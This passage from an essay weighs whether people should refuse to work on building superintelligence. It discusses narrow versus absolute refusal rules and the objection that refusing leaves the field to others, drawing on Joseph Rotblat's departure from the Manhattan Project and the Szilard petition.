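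A rule broad enough to forbid all auditing would also forbid paying to use Claude, because subscriptions help fund the next training run. The narrowest rule is the most defensible, because it forbids the work that creates the danger but allows work that might expose or reduce it. Someone who accepts this rule should refuse Coxon's old job but could take Hubinger's, provided their research didn't mainly help the company build stronger models.

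### Leaving the field to others

Critics reply that this kind of refusal keeps a person's conscience clean but leaves the work to people with fewer scruples. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that companies can reduce the danger by monitoring training more closely or delaying when something looks risky, but that they need a lead and some market power to do so. If the leaders paused now, he says, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

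Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least the next three years, so he doesn't share the belief that makes the moral question so pressing. Mechanize, an AI company that was hiring engineers, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of the company's. His reply still deserves an answer from people who are more worried than he is.

A strict deontologist could answer that each person is responsible for their own acts, so the careless companies would be to blame for theirs. This is very hard to accept when everyone's life is at stake. If a careful company could lower the risk of extinction from 40% to 35% by taking part, refusing would mean about 400 million more deaths in expectation. Many deontologists accept that a moral rule can give way to prevent a great enough harm, and extinction is the greatest harm there is.

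This objection is weaker against Mowshowitz's burden of proof than against an absolute ban. Nobody can measure the five-point reduction in the example, and lab staff have strong motives to believe in it. A rule that makes them refuse to take part unless the evidence is very good protects everyone else from their mistakes.

Refusing to take part also leaves less of the field to others than the reply suggests. One engineer who turns down a job hardly changes who leads AI development. A company that stopped for good might change that, but Irving's proposal would let it start again if its rivals didn't stop too.

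### Joseph Rotblat and the scientists who stayed

In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) finds two of today's arguments for building superintelligence in the reasoning of the physicists who built the atomic bomb: that the technology was inevitable, and that the enemy would build it. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls warned that an atomic bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. But Germany might be developing one, and they thought the best reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar weapon". James Chadwick, who later led the British mission to the Manhattan Project, decided in the spring of 1941 that the bomb was inevitable, and he began taking sleeping pills, which he was still taking 28 years later.

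Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked under James Chadwick in Liverpool. He disliked the idea of using science to make an atomic bomb, but concluded that the Allies needed one to deter Hitler from using one. Early in 1944 he joined the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico.

Rotblat described his departure in a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*. At a dinner in March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because Soviet soldiers were then dying in huge numbers to defeat Germany. He stayed for several more months because he still feared a German bomb. Late that year, Chadwick told him that the Germans had abandoned their project, and Rotblat asked to leave.

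American security officers suspected him of spying for the Soviet Union. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and told them instead that he was worried about his wife. He left Los Alamos on Christmas Eve. According to The Nation's *Philip Webber* (2026), he was the only physicist to leave the project for reasons of conscience.

Rotblat wrote that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. Those in the minority with a social conscience most often told him they stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others in that minority believed it would save American lives in the war against Japan, or feared that taking a stand would damage their careers.

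Some who stayed tried to influence how the government used the bomb. On 17 July 1945, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, wouldn't let the petition circulate there. Groves held it back until 1 August, and Truman never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

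Neither Rotblat nor the petitioners changed what happened in 1945. Rotblat stopped but didn't raise awareness, so he followed only half of SURA, and the project tested a bomb less than seven months after he left. The petitioners spoke up, but in secret and a day after that test, when the government no longer needed them to make the weapon work.

The Manhattan Project scientists' influence came after the war. Szilard and others campaigned successfully for a 1946 law that put American atomic energy under civilian control. In 1957 Rotblat helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to reduce the nuclear danger. Their discussions helped prepare the way for the partial nuclear test ban of 1963, and Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, a 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, concludes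 from the Manhattan Project that scientists have "considerable influence and agency". That describes what they achieved together after the war better than what any of them could do alone during it.

Rotblat is a better example of Mowshowitz's rule than of an absolute ban on taking part. He worked on a terrible weapon while he thought he had an extremely good reason, and he left when that reason disappeared. Colleagues who had joined for the same reason had lost it by the time Germany surrendered in May 1945, but they carried on. Lab staff who justify their work by pointing to a careless rival could follow Rotblat's example by deciding what evidence about that rival would make them leave.

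They are unlikely to get news as clear as his, because their rivals haven't given up. But they are much freer to speak than Szilard's petitioners, who couldn't tell the public that the bomb existed. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 petition to the American government, was published with 1,171 signatories, including Pachocki and Kaplan. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate.

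The Chicago petitioners could also accept that the bomb would exist and question only how the government would use it. A superintelligence might kill people without anyone deciding to use it as a weapon, so a worried researcher may have to object before the system is finished.

Some of the bomb's builders considered whether it might kill everyone by accident. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that it wouldn't. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, said there had never been any chance of this happening. Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.
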